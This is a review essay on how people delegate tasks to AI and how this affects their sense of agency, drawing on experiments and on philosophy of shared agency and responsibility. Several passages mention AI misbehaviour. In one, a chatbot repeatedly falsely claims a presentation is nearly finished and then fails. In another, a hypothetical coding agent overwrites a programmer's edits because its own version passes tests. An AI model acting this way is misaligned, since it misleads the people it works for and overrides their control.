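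Participants in the main version were given a choice between two real donations. By default, $5 went to the Against Malaria Foundation for a mosquito net that would protect one child. They could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International, which would give vitamin A to seven children. Both donations reduce the risk that a young child dies. Before choosing, some participants could hand the decision to an AI system, and others could hand it to another participant. Those who handed it over would never learn which charity received the money. The researchers carried out about one decision in ten, and participants knew this.

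In the first study, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% handed the decision to the AI and 6.75% handed it to another person. The second study used larger German and American samples that matched their populations on age and gender. In these samples, 27.8% chose the AI and 18.3% chose the other person.

People delegated a moral decision to AI more often when it had real consequences. While 25.9% said they would delegate a hypothetical donation to AI, 29.7% delegated a real one. When the alternative was another person, delegation fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. Hüholt and Szech note that much of the research that found people averse to AI making moral decisions asked about hypothetical cases or had people judge as observers. People may object to machines making moral decisions in general and still use one when the decision is theirs.

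Participants also rated their responsibility for the decision on a five-point scale. Those who delegated rated it about 0.76 points lower than those who decided for themselves, and the difference was 0.24 points larger when they delegated to AI. This may mean that delegation relieved them of responsibility, or that people who felt less responsible were more willing to delegate. Of the people who found the decision very difficult, 41% delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy, which is some evidence for the first explanation.

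When participants in the first study explained their choice, 44% of those who chose the AI said it would make a better decision, and 19% mentioned wanting to hand over responsibility. Among the fewer than 30 people who chose another person, 4% said that person would make a better decision, and 44% mentioned wanting to hand over responsibility. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that people chose the AI for accuracy and another person to avoid responsibility.

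Hüholt and Szech doubt that this is the full explanation and suspect that people adjust their opinion of AI to justify a choice they want to make for other reasons. Participants who could delegate to AI rated its ability to make moral decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and at 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person gave AI the same rating in both cases. The researchers told participants nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated human decisions and had no special moral insight.

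The result supports the second view on relief, but it is much weaker evidence that people trade control for accuracy, because participants had no information about accuracy. It also describes a minority, since more than 70% of participants made the decision themselves when they could have given it to AI at no cost. The decision was also about strangers, and a person who is glad to let a machine choose between two charities might be much less happy to let it choose her doctor.

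### Why people may prefer an adviser to a delegate

The result of a bargaining experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the second view. In the experiment, 243 people played in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Players took turns proposing a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, which the other two could accept or decline. Players received larger bonuses if their chips were worth more at the end.

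Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. The adviser suggested a move, which the player could edit or ignore. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. In all three games, players decided at each turn whether to use the help. After the last game, they said which kind they would choose if they played again.

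Zhu and colleagues measured each group's gain as a percentage of the most it could have gained. Groups without AI reached 53.7% in an earlier study.

| Kind of help | Players who would choose it again | Change in the group's gains, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 |
| No AI | 21% | – |

The most popular kind of help had no measurable effect on group results, while the delegate seemed to help groups most. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to what players did with the AI's suggestions. Accepted trades that began as AI proposals created more value than those players proposed themselves, although the difference was statistically reliable only in games with the adviser. The delegate's proposals went through unedited, but players often ignored the adviser, and when they asked it for a proposal they edited 29%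 of its suggestions, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 30% of players changed their proposal after hearing from the coach.

The players seem to have chosen control over money, as the first view predicts. Some said so themselves, including one who liked the adviser because "I still have full control." Zhu and colleagues also favour this reading, arguing that people who only wanted to save effort would have preferred the delegate.

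The evidence that delegation improved results is weak, however. The delegate's effect on groups, reported as significant in the abstract, was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. The groups without AI came from the earlier study, so players were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI. An increase of 8.4 points would also put groups with a delegate at about 62%, but three AI agents playing each other in a simulation reached only 59.5%, and players used the delegate for only about half of their proposals. Some of the increase is therefore probably due to chance.

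Players would also have had trouble noticing any benefit from delegating. The researchers deliberately did not tell them that the AI was better at the game than people. In games with the delegate, players who never used it for a proposal earned slightly more on average than players who did. Zhu and colleagues warn that better bargainers may have chosen to play without it, and they suspect that players who didn't delegate also benefited from the good trades that their opponents' delegates proposed. Either way, players had little reason to conclude from their own earnings that they should delegate.

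The experiment counts against an optimistic version of the second view, in which people try different arrangements and settle on whichever works best. The players didn't know they would gain by delegating, so the experiment doesn't show that people refuse to give up control for a known gain. To test that, researchers would have to tell players how well the delegate performs and make sure that whoever uses it keeps the benefit.

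Players who chose the adviser also let the AI choose the means most of the time. When they asked it for a proposal, they sent 71% of its suggestions unchanged. They kept the power of approval, but using it took some effort every turn. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a delegate with a short veto period might keep most of the gains, since the player could stop a bad move without having to approve every good one.

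### Giving up control to gain it elsewhere

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes people for whom the result was itself a kind of control, rather than something to weigh against control. The researchers studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used AI chatbots every day. The participants kept video diaries of their use, and the researchers interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours, sometimes together with a friend or relative.

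Participants most often reported that AI had increased their perceived agency, their belief that they could shape their own lives. Some gains were practical, such as when a man learned the name of a broken door part from a photograph. Others involved understanding their feelings, dealing with colleagues or finding their way through institutions. A father in Singapore used a chatbot to learn about his son's autism and felt better able to judge whether the clinicians knew what they were doing. He gave up some control over how he found information but felt he had more control over his son's care.

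These users also put up with serious errors. A business owner the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, and said that AI had helped her leave a religious cult and had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%. A medical student also kept using a chatbot that had given him a false figure while advising him on investments. He said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

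The participants in the 2015 forecasting experiments lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. One possible reason for the difference is that a forecasting algorithm does only one thing, so an error casts doubt on the only reason for using it. Rhonda had many other reasons to use her chatbot. Beacock and colleagues suggest that users ask how AI makes them feel about their own abilities and weigh that against the likely consequences of an error, rather than asking whether the machine is reliable.

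The finding may also be due to the researchers recruiting people who used AI every day, which would have excluded anyone who had given up after a bad experience. The study can show that some people keep using AI after serious errors, but not how common they are.

People with unpredictable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains, while those with secure lives mostly reported getting through tasks faster. A young man who worked in the semiconductor industry in Singapore said that AI had made no difference to his sense of control over his life, which had been strong since childhood. For people like him, a stronger sense of control may not be worth giving anything up for.

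Beacock and colleagues caution that some of the gains in capability people feel may be illusory, or may be confidence without new skill. Others may be real for now but weaken abilities that people need later. Several participants shared this worry. One American who used AI for data analysis caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum, and told himself that he was "getting dumb." Participants also rarely felt that AI gave them any influence over the job market, the government or the technology itself.

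If people do lose the skills, the trade is worse than it looks when they make it. Someone who lets a chatbot write all her difficult emails may get better emails and more respect at work this year, but find in five years that she can't write one without it. The study could not test this because it ran for only a few months in 2025 and relied on what people said about themselves. It also can't establish that AI caused the changes they described. Google, which makes one of the chatbots that participants used, funded the research and employs several of the researchers.

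It is also unclear how much control these people had given up. They mainly used chatbots, at a time when AI agents were not widespread. A person who asks a chatbot to write an email still decides whether to send it.

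## The view that people and machines can share agency

People who hold the third view think a person and a machine can share control of a task, as two people do when they carry a sofa down a staircase. Each controls part of what happens, and it would be odd for either to say that the other one moved the sofa. Similarly, someone who hands part of a task to an AI system might feel no loss, because she is still doing the task, with help. The first two views leave out this possibility because they treat control as something a person either keeps or gives away.

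### Acting through others and acting with them

In *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (2018) distinguished three ways people bring about what they want. In individual agency, they act directly on things they can control. In proxy agency, they get someone with the right resources, knowledge or means to act for them. In collective agency, they pool their knowledge and skills and act together. Bandura thought that people everywhere need a mixture of all three in everyday life.

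Ordinary delegation to an AI agent is proxy agency. The traveller who wants a week in Lisbon sets the goal, and the agent arranges the trip for her. Bandura was thinking mainly of people who cannot reach an outcome by themselves. The traveller could book her own flight, but she too is influencing the result through someone or something else.

Chai and Railton warn that a person who relies on a very capable assistant as a proxy may lose skills, or never develop them, and then begin to doubt whether she is in a position to question what it does. They would like AI agents to be "genuine collaborators on joint tasks", with some critical perspective, as well as tools. That would be closer to collective agency, which Bandura defines as requiring a common purpose. It is hard to establish whether a machine can share a purpose with anyone.

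### What partners feel

In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) suggest that researchers should draw on how people work with each other when studying how they work with AI. They are concerned with acceptance, because operators who lose their sense of agency over a system are less likely to accept its decisions and may never switch it on. People might accept a system more readily if they could feel that they were acting together with it.

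Le Besnerais and colleagues review several psychological accounts of what human partners feel. In one, called expansion of self-agency, a leader's feeling of control can grow to include the follower's actions. For example, a site manager who signals to a crane operator may come to feel that the crane's movements are partly her own doing. Followers tend to feel less control over actions they perform on request.

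The other accounts concern partners with similar control and equal responsibility. In joint agency, also called shared agency, partners keep a sense of "I" alongside the "we", while in we-agency only the "we" remains. The idea of we-agency comes from anecdotes about team sports, dance, military drill and crowds at concerts.

Le Besnerais and colleagues think the anecdotes are weaker evidence of we-agency than they seem. In one study, members of a string quartet described being absorbed in playing and changing direction without anyone having planned or started the change. The researchers who interviewed them interpreted this as we-agency, but they also wrote that musicians have to submit to the "will" of the music, which sounds more like a loss of agency altogether.

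They propose instead a "sense of joint agencies", in which each partner feels agency for her own part and for the other's, and the two feelings depend on each other. If the partnership breaks down, a person's feeling of agency for her own part should survive in shared agency, but in a sense of joint agencies it can disappear along with her feeling of agency for her partner's part.

| Account | Who it applies to | Predicted feeling of individual control |
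|---|---|---|
| Expanded self-agency | A leader with a follower | The leader's grows to cover the follower's actions |
| Shared agency | Equal partners | It remains, with a feeling of "we" beside it |
| We-agency | Equal partners | It dissolves into the group's |
| Sense of joint agencies | Equal partners | It remains while the person also feels agency for her partner's part, and can go when that goes |

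Under the last prediction, a person who cannot feel agency for a machine's part in joint work could also lose the feeling of agency for her own part. Le Besnerais and colleagues cite experiments in which this seemed to happen when a computer or robot replaced the human partner. They acknowledge that their account rests mostly on intentional binding, and researchers dispute what binding measures.

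Someone using an AI agent is usually closer to the site manager than to an equal partner, because she sets the goal and can stop the work. In the experiments with leaders, binding extended to the follower's action but not to the outcome of that action. If the same is true of office work, a programmer might feel that she made her coding agent edit a file without feeling that she fixed the bug.

### Bratman's conditions for a shared intention

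None of these feelings can show whether a person and a machine really act together, because people can feel control that they do not have. Pagliari and colleagues point out that designers could induce this false sense of control to keep operators attentive, though that would raise ethical questions.

Philosophers have looked for conditions that do not depend on such feelings. A central question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, is whether the ideas that explain acting alone can also explain acting together. Michael Bratman argues in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that they can. He starts from individual plans. Someone who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month has to work out how to get there, can't also buy a ticket to Paris for the same days, and doesn't reconsider the trip every morning. For Bratman, an intention is a state that guides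 a person's thinking and choices in these ways.

Two people share an intention, on his account, if five things are true:

1. Each intends that they do the thing together.
2. Each intends that it happen partly through the other's intention. This rules out getting a companion to Boston by throwing him in the trunk of the car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other as they go.
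4. Each person's intention lasts, other things being equal, if and only if the other's does.
5. Each can find out that all this is so.

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice, and a programmer works with a coding agent to fix the fault. The third condition is the easiest to satisfy, at least in behaviour. The programmer changes the server so that it refuses a second payment, while the agent changes the page so that the button works only once. When she edits a file, the agent rereads it and adjusts its own change. But strangers on a crowded pavement also adjust to each other, and Bratman does not think they are walking together. An agent that overwrites her edits because its own version passes the tests does not meet even this condition, and is treating her a little like the companion in the trunk.

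The fifth condition is partly met. The programmer can read the agent's plan and the record of what it did, though these may not fully explain its behaviour. Chai and Railton observe that people are opaque too, even to themselves, and still manage to live and work together.

It is less clear that the agent intends anything. It behaves in many of the ways Bratman expects of someone with an intention. It lists steps, such as reproducing the double charge and finding its cause, fills in the details when it reaches them, and leaves alone the files she told it not to touch. Its goal came from her, as Chai and Railton say is still usual for AI agents, but many employees also get their goals from someone else.

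Acting "together" is the difficult part, because the agent's goal is probably to fix the double charge, rather than to fix it with her. If she went to lunch, it would carry on. But Bratman allows people's intentions about each other to be implicit. They may amount to a disposition to notice when one has let a partner down and to put it right. An agent that reliably did this might come close enough to acting together with her.

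The example fits the fourth condition worst. If the programmer cancels the job, the agent stops, but if the agent gets stuck, she can fix the fault herself or start another agent. The agent therefore depends on her more than she depends on it. They depend on each other if she doesn't understand the payment code and the agent can't release a change without her approval, because then neither can finish alone. Her power of approval helps make them partners in that case, but if she turns on auto-approve, the agent can finish without her.

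Bratman uses this mutual dependence to solve a puzzle about control. It seems that nobody can intend that "we" do something, since nobody controls what the other person does. He answers that when each person's intention depends on the other's, each can be confident enough that the other will carry on. He sets aside special cases in which one party controls how the other acts, and the programmer's position looks much more like one of those. She can intend that the fault gets fixed because she can instruct the agent and stop it, and she doesn't have to rely on it the way a cellist relies on a violist.

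So the pair meets some of Bratman's five conditions fully, some partly and one only in special circumstances. They may still be acting together, because Bratman claims only that the conditions are enough for a shared intention. He leaves open whether other arrangements could also be enough.

### The objection that a machine has no commitments

Margaret Gilbert, who has long debated Bratman on this subject, would find the programmer's case weaker still. *Shared intention and personal intentions* holds that people share an intention if and only if they are jointly committed to intend something as a body. Any adequate account must also explain the obligations that sharing an intention creates. It is hard to see how a coding agent could be committed in this way, since it made no promise and has nothing to lose. If it abandons the job halfway through, the programmer may be annoyed, but it would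 be strange for her to feel betrayed.

Bratman's reply to Gilbert is also the best defence of the view that machines can share agency with people, although he doesn't discuss machines. He argues that people can act together without owing each other anything. He imagines a string quartet whose members insist that they have no obligations to one another. They can still play together, because each intends that they do so and adjusts to the others. He also doubts that a shared intention always creates obligations when the activity is immoral or someone was coerced or deceived. If acting together doesn't require obligations, a machine isn't ruled out just because it has none.

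The reply answers the demand for obligations, but not the whole objection. Bratman's musicians owe each other nothing, yet each of them intends to play the quartet. Someone who thinks that a coding agent only produces the outward signs of an intention can accept everything Bratman says about obligation and still deny that the agent shares an intention. The remaining disagreement is about whether something that functions as an intention counts as one.

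Obligations are also useful because they give people a reason to expect that their partners won't quit partway through. An agent's record of finishing what it starts can give a programmer similar assurance, but it doesn't give her anyone to complain to if the agent fails.

### Whether the pair is an agent of its own

A stronger version of the third view holds that people and machines can together form a new agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List (2021) builds on earlier work with Philip Pettit to give three conditions for being an agent. An agent must have states that represent how things are, which function as beliefs, and states that specify how it would like things to be, which function as goals. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs.

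List and Pettit applied these conditions to organised groups such as companies, courts and states. The main argument is that treating these groups as agents helps explain what they do. Economists predict a firm's behaviour by treating it as pursuing profit, and would struggle to predict it from the wishes of everyone who works there. List concludes that, without a special reason for doubt, we should accept that the firm really is an agent.

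A group can also reach decisions that most of its members oppose. Suppose a programmer, a tester and an AI reviewer decide whether to release the payment fix tonight. They should release it only if the fix is correct and tonight is a safe time.

| | Is the fix correct? | Is tonight safe? | Release tonight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tester | Yes | No | No |
| AI reviewer | No | Yes | No |
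| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on the two questions separately and follow the answers, they release the fix, even though two of the three think they shouldn't. If they vote directly on the release, they hold it back, even though a majority thinks the fix is correct and a majority thinks tonight is safe. List cites formal results showing that a group that wants consistent views usually can't settle each question just by counting its members' views on that question. The group's decision depends on its procedure as well as its members, and no member can approve it alone.

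List extends the three conditions to AI systems. A coding agent represents the state of the program, has a goal and acts to achieve it, so it could count as an agent by itself. He suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, running on social rather than electronic hardware. But he distinguishes agency in this thin sense from moral agency, which requires more.

The programmer and her coding agent still aren't a group agent. List says that cooperation alone isn't enough, and gives the example of workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents. Everything the pair does can be explained by what she wanted and what the coding agent did, without treating the pair as a third agent. A software company is a better candidate. If hundreds of people and AI agents write, check and release its code under standing rules, its behaviour may be hard to explain without treating the company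 as an agent, and the AI agents are then part of how it decides.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm takes a more modest position in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), a paper on self-driving cars and military robots. He accepts that such machines act in a limited sense, but describes what they do as collaboration under human supervision. People set the goal, watch the work and can step in, and the machine defers to them.

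This describes the programmer's case better than equal partnership does. She can still set the goal, approve the change and stop the work, while the agent chooses most of the means. People who value control can therefore share the work without giving up these powers. But the description holds only as long as she supervises. If she approves changes without reading them, the agent is in practice making her decision.

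### Who is responsible when joint work goes wrong

Suppose the fix cancels 4,000 genuine orders overnight. If the agent was a proxy or a supervised collaborator, people remain responsible. Chai and Railton think that for the near future, responsibility lies with whoever produced or used the AI system.

List suggests that responsibility for what an AI system does can be divided among the people who knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. In this case, the programmer who approved the change operated the coding agent, her employer authorised its use and the company that built it was its designer. How much blame each deserves depends on what they knew and how careful they were.

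The programmer may have read the change, the employer may have required tests and the developer may have checked the agent thoroughly, and the agent may still have made an error that nobody could reasonably have caught. If a human engineer had made the same decision, people might have blamed him for it, but here there may be nobody to blame. List calls this a responsibility gap. Others have argued that the makers of learning machines cannot be responsible for behaviour they can't predict. List doesn't think unpredictability alone excuses them, but he still thinks gaps are possible.

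Companies have produced gaps in responsibility without AI. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List would have held the company itself responsible, for example through its assets or its permission to operate, and defends the responsibility of groups at more length in *Group Responsibility* (2019).

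List thinks a similar approach to AI systems might be defensible. In his view, regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if someone has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that liability agreements can plausibly fill a gap only where there is an independent case for holding a group responsible.

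Chai and Railton suggest penalising an AI agent by limiting its resources or its freedom to act, much as courts fine companies even though companies have no feelings. But it may be hard to work out which agent to penalise, because a single process may involve several. Developers also continually update and replace agents, so the one that cancelled the orders might no longer exist by the time anyone investigated.

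Groups made up of both people and AI have had less attention. The programme for the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) opened with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether such a group agent could be blameworthy. If it could, the shop could be to blame for the cancelled orders even if no person in it was.

The feeling of sharing a task could also make people feel less responsible for the result. Bandura found that people excuse themselves for harm by displacing responsibility onto others, or by spreading it so widely that nobody bears it. An AI partner makes both easier, and in Hüholt and Szech's donation experiments, people who left a moral decision to AI reported feeling less responsible for it. A programmer who knowingly approved a change is answerable for that approval however much of the code the agent wrote, though she may say "we broke the checkout"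 and feel that half the blame belongs to the agent.

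## What people feel when they share a task with a machine

Whether the programmer minds handing part of her work to a coding agent probably depends more on how it feels than on Bratman's conditions. Psychologists have mostly studied that feeling in very small tasks, such as tapping a key to make a tone, because these let them swap a human partner for a machine without changing anything else.

### Human and computer partners

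*Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* (Sahaï, Pacherie and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail two influential experiments of this kind by Obhi and Hall (2011). In one of them, two people shared a space bar. Either could press it at any time, and the other then had to press it as quickly as possible. The first press produced a tone 200 ms later. Only the person who pressed first reliably reported feeling that they had caused the tone, yet both people showed intentional binding, the shortening of the perceived time between an action and its effect. The results were the same when the experimenters chose in advance who would go first.

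Obhi and Hall concluded that the pair had formed a "we", so that each partner felt some agency when either of them acted. In their other experiment, they hid the partner behind a curtain. The participant tapped a touchpad whenever she liked and believed that her partner could also cause the tone by tapping first, but her own tap always caused it. After each trial, the experimenters told her that she had caused the tone, that her partner had, or that they couldn't tell who had. Participants believed this feedback, but it didn't change their binding, even when they credited their partner.

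When the partner was a computer, the binding disappeared, even on trials where participants believed they had caused the tone themselves. The pad and the tone were the same, and only the supposed partner had changed.

Sahaï and colleagues point out that the participant always tapped the pad and always judged the time of her own tap, so the binding with human partners may have been the ordinary kind that people show when they act alone. This possibility makes the result with the computer more puzzling, because binding that came only from her own tap should have appeared with the computer too.

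Later studies found much the same. Le Besnerais and colleagues cite four papers in which a computer or robot replaced the human partner, and call the results "extremely consistent". Binding disappeared for both the machine's contribution and the participant's own. One of the four used connected handles that let human partners feel each other's force, so the effect isn't limited to tapping.

Sahaï and her colleagues also compared working with a partner to watching one. The participant responded to green circles on a screen and the partner responded to red ones. Each correct response produced a tone after a short delay, and the participant estimated how long the delay was. Participants judged the delay after a human partner's responses to be shorter when they shared the task with him than when they only watched. When the partner was a computer, sharing the task made no difference to their estimates.

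### What the loss of binding means

These results would count against the third view if binding measured the sense of agency, but binding may only measure whether people perceive one event as the cause of another. Wen and colleagues report that binding agrees with people's ratings of their own agency in some studies and not in others, and suggest that the ratings draw more on inference, expectation and bias. In Obhi and Hall's hidden-partner experiment, participants' reports of who had caused the tone followed the false feedback, while their binding depended on whether the partner was human.

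Perceived causation could explain that result without any sense of "we". Because the feedback came only after the tone, a participant who expected the computer to tap faster might have doubted, as she tapped, that her tap would count. She would have had less reason to doubt it with a human partner. Researchers could test this by telling participants that the computer was slow.

In some experiments, binding also occurs when people only watch somebody else act, which is easier to explain if binding depends on perceiving a cause. Other researchers failed to find this effect and suspect that it depends on a fixed, predictable delay. The experiments show that people perceive their own actions differently when their partner is a machine, but they are much weaker evidence that people feel less in control.

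### Whether "I" disappears into "we"

Ratings are a more direct test of we-agency, and they do show that people can feel they share control with another person. Le Besnerais and colleagues describe studies in which partners rated their experience on a scale from independent to shared control. Partners reported more shared control when they coordinated well, when they could predict each other and when they succeeded.

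In an experiment by Dewey and colleagues, two people used joysticks to follow a moving target. One could steer only left and the other only right. Participants rated their own control highest when both joysticks worked properly. Because they might have been taking credit for success, the researchers repeated the experiment and also asked them to rate their partner's control. Those ratings were also highest when both joysticks worked. A partner's ability to act can therefore increase a person's own feeling of control, at least when neither can do the task alone.

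But we-agency also requires the feeling of individual control to fall while the feeling of joint control remains. One study tested this by having pairs make the same movements at the same time, which should blur the line between them if anything does. Participants felt that they and their partner influenced each other's movements, but their ratings of their own agency did not fall. In other studies, working with a partner barely changed people's ratings of their own control, and those who reported more joint control also tended to report more individual control.

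Binding can't establish that people feel we-agency. If a person shows binding for her partner's action, she may feel that the two of them act as one agent, or she may feel agency for herself and for him separately. Le Besnerais and colleagues recommend abandoning the concept of we-agency "until proven otherwise", which seems right on this evidence.

Sharing a task may not feel like losing control, because a sense of "we" doesn't seem to replace the sense of "I". However, all of these ratings come from pairs of people, and a machine partner might not produce a sense of "we" at all.

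### What happens as the machine does more

Other researchers have varied how much of a task the machine does. In a simulated flight task, Berberian and colleagues (2012) found that people's sense of agency fell as control went from fully manual to fully automatic. Zanatto and colleagues later found that the sense of agency declined steadily as a machine became more autonomous.

In Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, the decline seems to have little to do with how much power people lose. Their participants inflated a balloon on a screen, earning a little money with each pump, and lost the money from that balloon if it burst. In one experiment, with 43 students, the computer did the pumping and the participant pressed a key to stop it. Only the start varied:

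| How the inflation started | Average rating of control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| The computer started it | 3.8 |
| The participant pressed a specified key within two seconds of a prompt | 4.1 |
| The participant pressed a specified key when she liked | 4.6 |
| The participant pressed any key when she liked | 5.1 |

The power to stop determined how much participants earned, and it was the same in every row. Choosing the key had no effect on the balloon, yet it added half a point to the feeling of control. People seem to have been rating how involved they were in starting the process. The freedom to choose the moment also added about half a point, whereas Zanatto and colleagues had found that restricting the timing of an action made no significant difference to the sense of agency. So it is not settled which kinds of involvement matter.

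Participants took slightly fewer risks when they felt less in control. Counting only balloons that didn't burst, they allowed an average of 20.5 pumps when the computer started the inflation and 21.7 when they pressed a specified key at a time of their choice. In a separate experiment, 55 students allowed an average of 17.0 pumps when they pumped by hand and 14.8 when the computer pumped. The students may have been more careful with the computer regardless of how much control they felt, because doing nothing while it pumped would eventually lose them their money, whereas doing nothing was safe when they pumped by hand.

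Chen and Zhang conclude from a statistical analysis that the sense of agency fully explains the effect of the automation level on risk-taking. But participants rated their sense of agency after each balloon, so someone who had just let a balloon grow large and stopped in time may have felt more in control because it went well. Studies of driving have found that highly automated assistance can make people take more risks, so the balloon results may not apply on the road.

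A machine's reliability also affects how much control people feel, though researchers disagree about whether it raises or lowers that feeling. In Chen and Zhang's last experiment, 51 students saw a warning when the balloon was roughly halfway to bursting. The warning appeared on 80%, 50% or 20% of trials, and participants knew which to expect. With the most reliable system, they rated their control at 3.9 and allowed 37.4 pumps, compared with 3.5 and 32.5 pumps with the least reliable one. The researchers estimate that the feeling of control accounts for only about a fifth of this effect on risk-taking. Most of the rest could be good sense, since a warning at the halfway point tells people that they can safely go on for a while.

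Vantrepotte and colleagues (2023) found the opposite, that operators felt more agency when a system was less reliable, and suggested that the operators were paying closer attention. Chen and Zhang think the kind of error explains the difference. Their system missed dangers, while the one in the earlier study raised false alarms. Having to check every alarm keeps a person involved in the task, whereas missed dangers leave them unable to predict what will happen next. This explanation is plausible, but neither study compared the two kinds of error directly.

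### When help makes people feel more in control

Automation can increase the sense of agency. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, cite experiments in which people steered an object towards a goal and felt more agency when a computer improved their performance. In one of these studies, this happened even though they knew the computer was helping. The assistance overrode some of their actions but brought the object closer to the goal.

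Nakashima and Kumada's own experiment shows that people can feel control over an outcome they don't control. Twenty-four people pressed a key to brake a moving circle so that it would stop near a goal. The researchers warned them that the computer would often stop the circle regardless of the key, and it did so in 90 of every 105 trials. Participants still rated their control over the stop at about 5.8 out of 10 on those trials, compared with about 6.8 when the key worked.

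The researchers could raise the false feeling slightly by making the circle flash when participants pressed the key. The average rating went from 5.8 to 6.1, even though the flash had nothing to do with stopping. A flash at a random moment lowered the rating, so the circle had to respond to the person, not just draw attention.

A coding agent that acknowledged each of the programmer's comments might have a similar effect whether or not it acted on them. Nakashima and Kumada want operators to feel involved so that they are ready to take over if the automation fails. That is a good reason to make a system responsive, but only if the operator can take over.

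### Whether people refuse help that makes them feel less in control

If people disliked losing the feeling of control enough, they would turn down help that reduced it. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, let 24 participants choose how much help they got. Participants steered a robot arm towards an object with a joystick while the system worked out a straight path to the same object. It then blended the two directions:

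*direction of the arm = a × the robot's direction + (1 − a) × the user's direction*

When *a* is 0, the user steers alone, and when *a* is 1, the robot chooses the direction. When *a* is 0.5, the arm moves diagonally if the user pushes left while the robot's path goes straight ahead. The arm moved only while users pushed the joystick, so they could stop it even when the robot did all the steering.

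In the first part of the study, the researchers set *a* themselves. Participants reported less agency as *a* rose, and more on trials where the arm took a longer path (correlation 0.52). This looks like a tradeoff between feeling in control and doing well, though not a strict one, because on some trials with a lot of assistance the arm took a nearly ideal path and participants still rated their agency above the midpoint of the scale.

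Participants then got a dial for *a*, which they could turn at any time while they picked up a bottle or a golf ball on a tee. They kept it at or near 0.5 in 54% of trials. Although assistance made them feel less in control, they chose nearly full assistance in 20% of trials and none in only 5%. The researchers had told them that speed didn't matter, which removed one reason to want help.

The preference for the middle is less informative, because the dial started at 0.5 and participants left it alone in two-thirds of trials. Collier and colleagues suspect that using the dial during the task took too much attention. They also caution that people with disabilities, who would be the main users of such an arm, may experience agency differently. In an earlier three-week study, people with spinal cord injuries needed less effort when a robot arm worked by itself, but on average they were more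 satisfied when they controlled it manually.

People may also care who is in control when they themselves are not. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots. The user operated the first by remote control. The second learned tasks from the user's demonstrations and then did them by itself. The third ran fully autonomously on its manufacturer's program, and a professional operated the fourth from a distance. The table gives the ratings that the researchers' statistical model implies for someone with no particular trust in the manufacturer or the professional.

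| Who programs or operates the robot | Does it act by itself? | Felt agency, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The user operates it | No | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it | Yes | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer programs it | Yes | 1.5 |
| A professional operates it | No | 1.4 |

Having a third party involved reduced people's sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy did. People felt about as little agency when a human professional controlled the robot as when it ran by itself on the manufacturer's program. This fits the experiments on the control premium, in which people paid to keep decisions from other people as well as from machines. Trust in the professional raised the predicted agency rating considerably, from 1.4 to 2.6, which is about the same as for a robot the user had taught.

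Yang and colleagues conclude that people can keep much of their sense of agency over an autonomous robot if they program it themselves. However, they also told participants that the user could take over that robot with a controller if she didn't like what it was doing. Their description of the fully autonomous robot didn't include this option. Participants may have been responding to being able to take over rather than to programming the robot.

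Preferences also depended on the task. For watering plants or bringing in the mail, more than 90% of those who stressed that the task was low-risk ranked one of the two autonomous robots first. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine, participants overwhelmingly preferred to operate the robot themselves. So they were willing to feel less in control of a chore unless a mistake could hurt someone. But the participants were all between 18 and 34 and had only read about the robots. Their preferences might change after a month of operating one.

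### From simple machines to conversational AI

The computers in the binding experiments supposedly only tapped a pad or spotted a coloured circle, and participants could not talk to them. Someone who has spent an afternoon discussing a bug with a coding agent may feel that she has a partner in a way that Obhi and Hall's participants did not. Whether the earlier results apply to her depends on why the machine partner made a difference.

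One explanation, which Sahaï and colleagues argue for, is that people understand and anticipate a partner's actions partly by simulating them with the brain systems they use for their own actions, and that this is harder when the partner doesn't move like a person. In an experiment by Chaminade and colleagues, participants moved an arm back and forth while watching a humanoid robot make a different movement. Watching the robot disturbed their own movement only if it moved like a human. If this explanation is right, a language model may be no better a partner than the computer behind the curtain, however well it converses, because it has no body.

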